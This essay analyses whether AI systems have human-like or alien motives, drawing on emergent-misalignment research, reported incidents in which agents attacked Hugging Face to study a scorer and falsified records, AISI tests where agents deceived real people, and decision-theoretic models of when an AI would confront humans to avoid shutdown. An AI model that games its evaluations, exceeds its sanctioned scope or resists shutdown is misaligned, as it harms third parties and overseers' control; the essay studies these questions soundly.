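The motive in those answers is human-like, because a familiar kind of villain would have it, but it is not benign. The model acquired it in a less human way, since a programmer who starts leaving security holes in customers' software doesn't normally also start admiring the Nazis.

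Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI suggested an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). A model trained on a large amount of text can write as many different characters, and training it on sabotaged code may make it more likely to write as a bad one. The researchers compared the internal activity of models before and after this kind of training and found a pattern that responded most strongly to passages quoting morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern in an ordinary model made it give misaligned answers. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behaviour.

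This is better evidence for human drives than a list of misdeeds, because it connects what happens inside the network to characters in human writing. It is only partly reassuring, since human writing includes many villains. It is also compatible with the alien drives hypothesis. If a network can play both the helpful assistant and the villain, something about the network must determine which one it plays, and that something need not resemble either character.

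In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure models' preferences directly. They made models choose between many pairs of outcomes, then looked for a set of scores, one per outcome, that would explain the choices. Gallow represents desires in a similar way. A single set of scores explained larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. From choices about saving people in different countries, the researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

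Selfishness and favouritism between nations are recognisably human, and neither is benign. But it isn't clear that the experiment found a motive. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell argued in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that the preferences a model expresses can depend heavily on how researchers set up the survey, including whether they allow a neutral answer. Someone who has to choose which of two strangers to save will pick one even without a preference. A slight bias in a model's forced choices could therefore look like a firm exchange rate between lives.

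Answers that change with a question's wording are a reason to doubt that GPT-4o would act on a ten-to-one exchange rate in a real decision. They aren't a sign of alien motives, because people's survey answers change with the wording too. Watching what a model does over a long period when a task goes badly helps show what motivates it.

### What the Hugging Face attackers wanted

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym when about 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the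 agents wrote down as they worked.

Each task required an agent to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. ExploitGym estimates that this was impossible for about 30–40% of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and within hours they worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything.

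The agents didn't think this would be enough. They had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. So they set out to learn how the scorer worked, hoping to find clues in Hugging Face's private data. As the investigators understood it, OpenAI's scorer didn't read transcripts, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the flags they already had.

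Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand the scorer, rather than to steal answers. They used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
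| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The main reason seemed to be understanding the evaluator for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. These figures are rough because the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully, and they found that the model they used for their analysis often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

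The correlation heuristic predicts this motive fairly well. If scoring well earns reward across many different tasks, a model may come to care about scores and whatever produces them. A human equivalent is a student who faces an impossible exam and breaks into the office to look at the marking scheme. But the student probably wants good marks to get something else, such as a job, and it is unclear whether the agents wanted anything beyond the score.

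The agents' behaviour towards one another looks more human. Many shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances. One agent promised to take part in such an experiment, then tried to put it off. Another pressed it to keep its word because the results would help hundreds of others. The first agent reasoned that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget but that fairness was in favour, and it apparently went ahead.

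This behaviour may have explanations other than loyalty. Some of the volunteers believed that they had already lost their chance of a good score, so they had little to lose. A researcher also told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases. That training might have produced the same behaviour without anything like loyalty, although people may learn to be loyal in a similar way.

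The transcripts are direct evidence that an agent can know an action is out of bounds without caring enough to avoid it. Agents often recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. One reasoned that attacking it was outside the intended scope of the task, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. People also often excuse their actions by saying that others are doing the same. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts only rarely limited what the agents did, and they found no agent that tried to alert a human.

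There were exceptions. One agent decided the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the group for permission to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. A third vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security, and the second agent obeyed. So moral knowledge did affect what some of these agents did, though much less than the score did.

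Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to motives, since a model trained on human text will tend to describe its reasons in human terms. Still, the agents went to great lengths to falsify the records of their actions but made little effort to disguise their reasoning, which is some evidence that they weren't writing it for an audience. It is less clear how far the findings apply to other systems, because about 95% of the agents were copies of a single OpenAI research model that the company didn't intend to release.

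### The low rating for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 with a system card, a developer's report on its tests of a new model. The *System Card* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Three weeks earlier, in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low", explaining that recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

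Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 had the best results so far on an automated audit that puts models through thousands of simulated scenarios, and that it was much less likely than other recent models to go beyond the limits people had set. Anthropic had also extended its alignment testing to include impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents. These tests are much more informative than polite conversation, because an impossible task led OpenAI's agents to start cheating. Anthropic acknowledges that its testing still has limits.

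But a low risk of catastrophe doesn't imply good motives. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which sets out the reasoning behind the rating, argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argues that the models probably don't have strong hidden abilities, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from some kinds of misalignment. A lack of hidden abilities and effective safeguards could keep the risk low even if a model's motives were bad. Anthropic also lists the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes. A model with good motives and one pretending to have them will be hard to tell apart if both know they are being tested.

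METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release to see whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR did not try to assess the model's alignment, so its test doesn't settle the question either.

Some outside readers have questioned how Anthropic reaches such ratings. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* examines the card for an earlier model, whose alignment risk Anthropic had rated "very low". It praises the card's honesty about its limits but argues that some of its reassuring conclusions go further than the evidence. It adds that this doesn't show the model to be unsafe. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card for a later model, the blogger thezvi tentatively accepts that the risk of misalignment is still low. But he complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a new model has crossed a threshold.

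## The argument that most available actions are harmless

Suppose that no amount of testing tells us what an AI wants. We might still expect it to leave us alone, for a reason that takes four lines to set out:

1. An AI with an arbitrary goal has a very large number of actions open to it.
2. Most of those actions would harm nobody.
3. We have no reason to expect it to prefer a harmful action in particular.
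4. So it will probably act harmlessly.

Few people seem to have defended this argument in print. Writers who are hopeful about AI usually appeal to training or incentives instead. But the argument is valid under conditions close to what many pessimists assume.

### A machine with twenty buttons

Suppose a machine can press exactly one of 20 buttons. Nineteen each play a different tune, and the other fills the building with poison gas. We know nothing about the machine's preferences, so we model how much it likes each outcome as an independent random draw from the same distribution. It presses the button whose outcome it likes best.

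All 20 scores come from the same distribution, so if we ignore ties, each outcome, including the gas, has a 1/20 chance of being the favourite. The machine therefore has a 95% chance of playing a tune. In general, if *k* of its *n* actions are harmful, the chance that its favourite is harmful is *k*/*n*. This holds whether the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 or bunched around an average.

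The machine's ranking of the 20 outcomes will almost certainly differ from yours, though. It is equally likely to be any of about 2.4 billion billion possible orders, and only one of those matches yours.

This is awkward for anyone who argues that an AI's goals will be alien because they are effectively random. The same ignorance about goals that makes alien preferences so likely also makes the gas unlikely, unless they also assume something like the instrumental convergence thesis.

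But this holds only if each action has one certain outcome, which real actions rarely do, and every outcome's score comes from the same distribution. Suppose instead that the machine's score for each tune is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, while its score for the gas is equally likely to fall anywhere between −100 and 100. The average score is 0 for both, yet the chance that the gas is the machine's favourite rises from 5% to about 50%, because the gas beats every tune whenever its score is above 1. If an AI is likely to have stronger preferences for or against actions that change the world a lot, and harmful actions tend to change it more than harmless ones, then *k*/*n* is too low.

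### What are the options?

Suppose an AI controls a dam whose gate has 1,000 settings, and the widest ten would flood the village downstream. If how strongly it prefers each setting is drawn independently from the same distribution, the chance of a flood is 1%. If it instead cares only about whether the reservoir rises, falls slowly or empties into the village, and its preferences for these three outcomes are drawn the same way, the chance is 1/3.

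There really are 1,000 settings, but that is weak support for the 1%, because under most goals that anyone can describe, neighbouring settings are about equally good. A machine whose goal was the strongest possible current would open the gate fully, even if another thousand safe settings were added in the middle.

We also need to decide which effects count as harm. Closing the gate keeps the village dry but might ruin farms that depend on the river. A setting that is fine for an hour might kill all the fish if the machine keeps it for a month. The more side effects we include, and the longer the period we consider, the fewer settings are harmless.

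Sometimes most of the options are harmful. After a week of heavy rain, a dam might burst if its gate is too far closed, and the village below might flood if it is too far open, so only a narrow range is safe. Most positions of the steering wheel would take a car off a mountain road. The kitchen robot described earlier has mostly harmless options because it can do little damage with a spoon. An AI that runs a power grid or a hospital ward may have to keep choosing from a small set of safe actions that may not include doing nothing.

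The third line of the argument fails if harmful actions tend to be useful. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done countless other things, but they thought the attack would help them get a good score.

### A hundred thousand choices

Even if every premise is true, the fact that most actions are harmless is reassuring only if the machine makes few choices. Suppose each choice independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. The chance that *m* choices are all harmless is then 0.9999ᵐ. The chance of at least one harmful choice is about 1% over 100 choices, 9.5% over 1,000, 63% over 10,000, and more than 99.99% over 100,000.

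Real choices are unlikely to be independent, because an agent usually keeps the same goal from one choice to the next. At one extreme, one machine in 10,000 makes only harmful choices and the rest make none. The average rate of harm is the same as before, but a machine picked at random has a 99.99% chance of doing no harm, however many choices it makes. This is more reassuring if the machines are all different. If they are all copies of one model, there is a one in 10,000 chance that every copy makes only harmful choices, and otherwise none of them ever does any harm.

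The severity of the harm also matters, and a count of harmless actions doesn't measure it. Suppose one choice in 10,000 is harmful. If that choice breaks a plate, the harm is minor. If it kills a million people, that is an average of 100 deaths per choice. If it kills everyone, we can't learn from the mistake or make up for it with the next 9,999 choices.

### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

Kiel Brennan-Marquez has published a related empirical argument, based on how creatures with conflicting goals have treated one another rather than on how many actions they could have taken. He concludes that a powerful AI would most likely cooperate with us, avoid us or ignore us, and that it is highly unlikely to subjugate or eradicate us.

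Bees are his main example of cooperation. He imagines bees in 10,000 BC writing papers about the growing abilities of humans, who might one day pursue goals catastrophic for bees. The bees would have been right that there was some risk, but they would have overestimated it because they didn't understand that pollination would give humans a reason to protect them. Cooperation can also develop between animals that could be enemies. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves roam near their young, and the leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away while the monkeys help the wolves find rodents.

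Humans and jellyfish can hurt each other, but we mostly swim away or dive somewhere else. We could probably come close to wiping jellyfish out if we made it a priority, but other things matter more to us. Brennan-Marquez adds that criminal gangs and large companies often prefer finding new markets to destroying their rivals, because rivals fight back and the fight gets more expensive the longer it lasts.

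Finally, we hardly think about plankton at all. Brennan-Marquez finds this the most plausible model for how a far more capable AI would treat us. An AI that wanted to master Go, or to make art of its own, might affect our lives no more noticeably than we affect the lives of plankton.

He expects some readers to reply that an AI would be much more powerful than any of these creatures. He answers that power makes it easier to avoid a threat as well as to destroy it. If we invented a way to kill whole schools of jellyfish instantly, the same technology might let a diver kill just the one in the way, and we would probably prefer that. The choice depends on which option takes less effort, and we can't tell which that is just from knowing that an AI is powerful.

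The point is sensible, but the historical evidence is weaker than it looks. Brennan-Marquez is still relying on a count, and the result depends on which species he includes. He notes that we avoid or ignore vastly more species in the sea than there are mammals we have ever dealt with. If we counted only large animals living on land that people wanted to farm, the record would be much grimmer. A survey of living species would also omit species that people have wiped out, such as the dodo.

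The reasons Brennan-Marquez gives would also protect us less than his examples suggest. Gangs avoid wars because their rivals can retaliate, but the threat of retaliation would do less to deter something vastly stronger. Bees are safe partly because they are hard to replace, unlike the horses in Soares's comparison. Brennan-Marquez accepts that an AI might in some sense "farm" us, but suggests this need not be a catastrophe, since domestication seems to have worked out well for Bengal cats. It has worked out badly for battery hens, which are fed regularly but kept in cramped cages.

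He also concedes that indifference can be deadly. Humans have destroyed many rainforest species without any hostility towards them, and an AI that wanted to turn the Earth into a perfect sphere would probably destroy our civilisation. He allows that the prospect of an AI that enjoyed human suffering might be so horrifying that we should take very costly precautions against it, however unlikely it is. So if his argument works, it lowers the probability we should give to a catastrophe, but it doesn't show that we can ignore the risk.

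### When would it pay to fight?

Another important difference between jellyfish and us is that jellyfish can't switch humans off. We might shut down an AI even if it leaves us alone, so the comparison should include that risk to the AI. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when removing the risk would be worthwhile for the AI.

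In his model, an AI earns a fixed reward, taken here as one unit for simplicity, for every turn it keeps running. If it cooperates, humans shut it down with probability *p* each turn, and once shut down, it earns nothing. If it confronts them, it loses a one-off amount *C* as well as that turn's reward, but nobody can shut it down afterward. The AI also discounts future rewards by a factor γ per turn. When γ is 0.99, a reward next turn is worth 99% as much as the same reward now.

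A cooperative AI has a probability of 1 − *p* of surviving each turn, so the next turn's reward is worth γ(1 − *p*) now, the reward after that is worth γ(1 − *p*) squared, and so on. Adding all of these up gives

1 / (1 − γ(1 − *p*)).

An AI that confronts humans at once gets

γ / (1 − γ) − *C*.

With γ at 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per turn, cooperation is worth about 50.25 units and confrontation is worth 99 minus the loss it causes the AI. Confrontation is therefore the better option for the AI if that loss is less than about 48.75 units, or roughly 49 turns of work. Other values give very different limits. The first three rows below use Saklakov's examples, and the last two apply his formula to new examples.

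| γ | Chance of shutdown per turn | Confrontation pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | −0.33 (so it never pays) |
| 0.99 | 0.01% | −0.02 (so it never pays) |
| 0.9999 | 1% | about 9,900 |

This calculation doesn't depend on how many harmless actions the AI has. If γ is 0.9999 and the chance of shutdown is 1%, the AI could have a billion harmless actions and all of them would be worse for it than a confrontation that lost it 9,000 units. Similarly, an impatient AI, or one that humans were very unlikely to shut down, would have no reason to fight even if its goals were completely unlike ours.

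Saklakov argues for the stronger conclusion that an AI will almost always have a reason to take control if it is misaligned, which he defines as having goals that include no objection to harming or disempowering people. But some of the misaligned AIs in his own examples would lose by taking control. When γ is 0.99 and the chance of shutdown is 1%, for instance, an AI that faces a penalty of 50 units for taking control does better to cooperate.

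He also assumes that an attack always succeeds. Suppose instead that the AI loses one unit by attacking and is shut down immediately if the attack fails. The AI in the first row of the table would then need more than about a 52% chance of winning for an attack to be worthwhile. This constrains an AI only slightly stronger than we are, but not one that could beat us easily.

Saklakov then argues that if fighting would leave the AI worse off, humans can safely trust it, and peace can last. Otherwise, he argues, people who understood its incentives would try to shut it down first, and the AI would expect this, so there would be no stable peace. However, he keeps *p*, the chance of shutdown, fixed throughout. If trusting the AI meant never shutting it down, *p* would be zero, and the AI would lose a turn's reward plus *C* by fighting and gain nothing. But this peace would depend on our promising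 never to use the off switch, which we would need if we were wrong about what else the AI wanted.

Saklakov and Brennan-Marquez disagree partly about words. Brennan-Marquez would say that an AI that copied itself to a computer where nobody could find it was avoiding us, while Saklakov counts evading oversight as a form of confrontation. If escape takes fewer resources than violence, both could be right about the same AI, which would remove our control over it and then leave us alone. Whether that would be acceptable to us depends on what the AI did next.

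### How often do AI agents cross the line?

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well seven AI models could attack simulated computer networks. Its *Incident Report*, published that August, describes 122 test runs. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action on the real internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. The most serious involved deceiving people to try to get malicious code into public software.

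So about 8% of the runs went beyond what the testers had intended, but the rate varied a lot between models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these 10 runs to the company's model Mythos 5, or about one in five of that model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their 44.

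Most of what the agents did was presumably harmless. If each run had involved 1,000 actions (an invented figure), only about one action in 6,400 would have been on AISI's list. The same test would look very reassuring to someone counting actions and alarming to someone counting runs.

These rates don't measure how often AI agents misbehave in ordinary use. UK AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to measure everything the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going outside its limits. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. But some agents went outside their limits even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and that there is no clear sign of it outside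 testing.

AISI found no evidence that anyone came to harm, but this was partly luck. A person reviewing the malicious code rejected it, and AISI says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided. Someone who judged actions only by their results would count these attempts as harmless.

A much larger set of tests gives a much lower rate. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations' systems, or about one organisation per 47,000 runs. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because AISI counted attempts as well as successful break-ins, and many of Anthropic's runs may have given the model no way to reach a real system. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but in these cases they did. One of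 the three models stopped when it noticed that it had reached a system unconnected with the exercise.

In another AISI study, however, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed case. A rate from one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another, and the models tested may also differ.

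AISI's explanation for the July incident is that the agents were trying to complete the task, not picking blindly from a long list of actions. The *k*/*n* result leaves out this kind of link between harm and usefulness.

The attacks would be less worrying if the agents hadn't known that their targets were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they knew, using simulated copies of the original task. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

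Anthropic restarted the original run from a particular point and let the model continue. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack on the public software project in 83% of these replays. Three other models, under similar conditions, did so in between 0% and 13%. All four could have typed an enormous number of harmless commands at that point, so the number of harmless options can't explain why Mythos 5 attacked so much more often than the others.

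## What a rational agent with random desires would choose

If an AI does harm because the harm serves something it wants, we would like to predict which actions will serve its wants. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis implies that we can do this even if we have no idea what the AI wants, because survival, resources and the other things on his list help with almost any goal. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow tests the thesis mathematically by assuming that a superintelligent agent has random desires and working out what it would be rational for that agent to do.

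### Useful to have and rational to pursue

A billion dollars would help Gallow do many things he wants. But he is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might well fail.

Power can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Bostrom says that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, and infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Gallow thinks this is a bad inference because it leaves out the costs, the risks and the alternatives. If an agent's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, it would be irrational for it to stop on the way to gather resources or improve its mind, because that would delay the milk.

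The claim that power is useful can even be true by definition, if "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively with no downside. But free birthday candles are useful to have too, and Gallow points out that nobody should conclude from this that superintelligent robots will wave birthday candles around.

Some people suggested to Gallow that acquiring resources and technology would have only small downsides for a superintelligent agent, so it would be more willing to pursue them. He replies that a downside is just something you don't want, so anyone who says the downsides are small is already assuming something about the agent's desires. This reply seems too quick. If one agent needs ten years to make a billion dollars and another needs an afternoon, the faster one gives up much less of what it could otherwise have done with its time. Unless it hates being rich, its speed makes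 the money more worth pursuing.

### What counts as a different outcome

Gallow's agent gives every possible world a score, but it usually can't be sure which world an act will lead to. The expected utility of an act is the average score of the worlds it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(*A*) = Σ *D(W)* × *P*ₐ*(W)*

Here *D(W)* is the score of world *W*, and *P*ₐ*(W)* is the probability of *W* if the agent does *A*. An act with a 75% chance of leading to a world that scores 8 and a 25% chance of leading to one that scores 4 has an expected utility of 7. A rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Decision theorists disagree about how to work out the probabilities, but Gallow's main results hold whoever is right.

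We also have to decide how much detail a world includes. Suppose a drinks machine has a button for each drink and one more that picks a drink at random. If worlds differ only in which drink you get, no preferences could make the random button better than all the others, because your favourite drink has its own button. If worlds also include how you got the drink, you could like the random button best because you enjoy the surprise.

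Gallow calls a decision "small-world" if two different acts could lead to the same world, and "grand-world" if they never could. He thinks real decisions are grand-world. An AI that mostly wants to calculate the digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to turn humanity's atoms into something else. We would miss that possibility if we described only the result and not how the AI got it.

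### Five results

Gallow draws the scores at random under the three conditions given earlier, then proves five propositions about decisions with a single step.

1. If two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each over the other.
2. In a grand-world decision, for any act you like, infinitely many possible desires make it better than every alternative.
3. An agent with random desires is as likely to prefer *A* to *B* as to prefer *B* to *A*.
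4. If every world's score comes from the same normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), then in a grand-world decision an agent is more likely to choose an act the less that act leaves to chance.
5. In a grand-world decision with *n* possible acts, the agent has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given one.

The first two are easy to prove. For any act, such as standing on one leg, we can give a score of 10 to every world in which the agent does it and 0 to every other world. That act is then the best thing the agent can do. This doesn't contradict Bostrom, who claimed only that agents are *likely* to pursue the things on his list.

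Proposition 3 is about likelihood. To see why it holds, suppose an agent's scores make it prefer tea to coffee. Flipping every score to the other side of the average, so that a world 3 points above it moves to 3 points below, makes the agent prefer coffee to tea. Under Gallow's conditions, the flipped scores are as likely as the original ones, so the two preferences are equally likely.

### Why some acts are still more likely than others

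When there are three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be the best, even if the two acts in any pair are equally likely to be the better one. In a race between several steady runners and an erratic one with the same average time, the erratic runner beats any particular steady runner about half the time but wins more than a fair share of races. This is because the winner has to beat everyone at once, and the erratic runner more often has an exceptionally good day. The erratic runner also comes last more often.

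The expected utility of an act with one certain outcome is a single random score, which might be very high or very low. An act that could lead to any of four worlds has an expected utility that averages four random scores. High and low scores partly cancel out, so the result is usually closer to the average.

Gallow illustrates Proposition 4 with three acts that the agent has about a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of choosing. We get those figures if the acts spread their probability evenly over one, two and four worlds. When the scores are normal with standard deviation σ (a measure of how widely they vary), the standard deviation of an act's expected utility is

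σ × √(Σ *P*ₐ*(W)*²).

The square root is √1 = 1 for the act with one certain outcome, √(¼ + ¼) ≈ 0.71 for the act with two equally likely outcomes, and √(4 × 1/16) = 0.5 for the act with four.

If three acts have standard deviations *a*, *b* and *c*, the chance that the act with standard deviation *a* is best is

1/4 + arcsin(*r*)/2π, where *r* = *a*² / √((*a*² + *b*²)(*a*² + *c*²)),

with the angle in radians. For the certain act, *r* is 1/√(1.5 × 1.25), or about 0.73. Its arcsine is about 0.82, and dividing by 2π gives 0.13, so the chance is 0.25 + 0.13 = 0.38.

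| Equally likely worlds | Standard deviation (in units of σ) | *r* | Chance that the agent chooses the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 29% |

All three chances are above 25%, the minimum that Proposition 5 gives for three acts. Even an act so unpredictable that its expected utility is always almost exactly average is best whenever the other two fall below average, which happens a quarter of the time. The minimum drops quickly as the number of acts grows, to 12.5% with four acts and about one in 524,000 with 20, so it guarantees very little when an agent has many options.

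Differences in predictability also matter more when there are more acts. The *k*/*n* result for the machine with 20 buttons relied on every button having one certain outcome. If the poison gas is still certain but each of the 19 tunes could lead to any of four equally likely worlds, then with normal scores the chance that the machine releases the gas rises from 5% to about 19%. If instead the tunes are certain and the gas could lead to any of four equally likely worlds, the chance falls to about 0.35%.

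Whether this bias makes an agent more dangerous depends on whether harmful acts are unusually predictable. A commenter on Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, thought an agent with this bias would tend to eliminate other agents, because the world would be more predictable without them. Gallow answered that the outcome of trying to eliminate humanity might depend on how people responded, which could make it less predictable than leaving them alone. He thinks self-improvement may also leave a lot to chance, because an agent can't easily foresee what it will choose once it is cleverer. The bias may also be small, just as people asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034 but very unlikely to say either.

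This way of measuring predictability also counts a trivial uncertainty as much as an important one, because Gallow gives every world an unrelated score. If an act will certainly cure a disease but might leave a teaspoon in either of two places, it could lead to two different worlds. Its standard deviation therefore falls from 1 to 0.71, though hardly anyone would say the act leaves the outcome to chance.

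### Decisions with several steps

Becoming powerful takes more than one step, and an agent with a long plan may not be able to rely on itself to finish it. Suppose someone on a diet is thinking of buying a box of chocolates and eating one a day. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts that he will eat them all tonight, so he doesn't buy the box. A *resolute* chooser buys the box and sticks to the plan. Decision theorists disagree about which way of choosing is rational, so Gallow considers both.

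In one of his examples, the agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. Suppose there are ten prizes, and an agent that waits until the last day has to take the last one. The agent then has ten possible plans, one for each prize. If its scores for the prizes all come from the same distribution, each plan has a 10% chance of being best. Nine of the plans start with waiting, so a resolute agent has a 90% chance of waiting on the first day. A sophisticated agent also has a 90% chance, because it compares the first prize with the best of the other nine, and the first prize has only a 10% chance of beating them all.

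Gallow concludes that random desires make an agent more likely to choose acts that allow more choices later. This tendency does not always favor staying alive, even though a dead agent makes no choices. In his counterexample, the agent can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. With a limit of five rounds, there are six plans, and five of them begin with pulling the trigger. An agent equally likely to choose any plan would therefore have a five in six chance of playing.

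This is less absurd than it sounds, because Gallow's worlds are whole histories of the universe, and an agent can give a high score to a history in which it dies young. An agent with random desires has no special dislike of dying. But the game is unusual because risking death is the only way to get another choice. More often, death takes away later choices, and then the same bias would favour survival. Gallow accepts that this may happen in some decisions, but he denies that there is a general bias towards survival, and he finds none towards resources, technology or self-improvement either.

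That conclusion is weaker than it looks. Bostrom's thesis is about a wide range of situations, so it can still be true despite some exceptions, and Gallow can't say how common those exceptions are.

Other writers have also questioned whether an agent would try to survive just because survival is useful. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that something can help an agent achieve one goal without helping it achieve its goals as a whole. For example, a machine might want to finish translating a novel but also want its operators to be able to switch it off. Staying on would help it finish the translation, but resisting the operators might still be the worse choice.

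*The Veto Variable* (2026) gives a simpler argument that doesn't need any general bias. If an agent needs an hour to achieve its goal, being switched off after ten minutes is bad for the goal by definition. This is hard to dispute, but it applies only to goals that require the agent to keep running, and it doesn't show that the benefits of resisting a shutdown would outweigh the drawbacks.

### Keeping one's desires

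Gallow does find some support for one item on Bostrom's list, the tendency to preserve one's current goals. Suppose an agent with random desires can travel to Athens or Berlin and cares only about where it ends up. Before choosing, it can take a pill that would make it prefer Athens. There is a 50% chance that it already prefers Athens, in which case the pill makes no difference. Otherwise, it prefers Berlin, and the pill would make it choose the wrong city. The agent therefore never gains by taking the pill.

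In a grand-world version, the agent might also care about whether it takes the pill. It then compares three worlds: Athens with the pill, Athens without it and Berlin without it. If their scores come from the same distribution, each has a one in three chance of being the best, so the agent has a two in three chance of refusing. With nine cities to choose from, it would have a 90% chance of refusing. Refusal is more likely because an agent that keeps its desires can still choose whichever city it likes best, while taking the pill commits it to the city it would choose with its new desires.

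An agent sometimes has to let a desire change in order to satisfy it. Gallow imagines an agent that wants to press the left of two buttons as many times as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want to press the right one instead, and pressing the right button makes it want to press the left. If the agent refused to let its desire change, it could never press the left button.

An agent that wants to keep its desires might resist people who want to shut it down and change its desires, so this result gives some support to Bostrom's worry. But Gallow doesn't think it shows that catastrophe is likely. People might threaten an agent's desires in some ways and help to satisfy them in others, depending on what they are.

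### One plan or all the plans

Suppose an AI has 1,000 possible plans for a project, 900 of which begin with building a better tool, and each plan leads to one certain outcome. By Proposition 3, if we compare any plan that includes the tool with any plan that doesn't, the AI is equally likely to prefer either one. But if the plans' scores all come from the same distribution, there is a 90% chance that the best plan includes the tool.

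In a discussion of Gallow's draft, a commenter's main objection was that almost all of the best plans could start with improving technology, even though an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. To test Bostrom's thesis, we should compare all the plans that contain a step with all the plans that lack it, because comparing single plans doesn't tell us whether the agent will take the step.

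The objection is correct, and Gallow's own example of the ten prizes depends on the same kind of comparison. When the commenter first described a case where technology and resources gave an agent more control over the future, Gallow replied that there were two opposing biases. More plans contain the step that gains power, which makes the agent more likely to take it. But those plans also leave more to chance, which makes the agent less likely to choose them. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

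The bias against unpredictable plans can be strong. Suppose each of the 900 plans with the tool could lead to any of four equally likely worlds, while the other 100 plans still have certain outcomes. If the scores are normally distributed, the chance that the best plan includes the tool falls from 90% to about 1.5%. The best of 1,000 plans needs an extremely high expected utility, and an average of four unrelated scores is much less likely to be that high than a single score.

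The commenter then changed the case to remove both biases. The state of the world consists of 1,000 numbers, and the agent has a million steps to change them. An ordinary action changes one number by 0.01. If the agent spends a step improving its technology, its later actions change a number by 0.1. Nothing is uncertain, and the better technology doesn't give the agent a longer list of actions. The commenter still expected that, with most random goals, the agent would choose to improve its technology early. Gallow didn't answer this version in the discussion.

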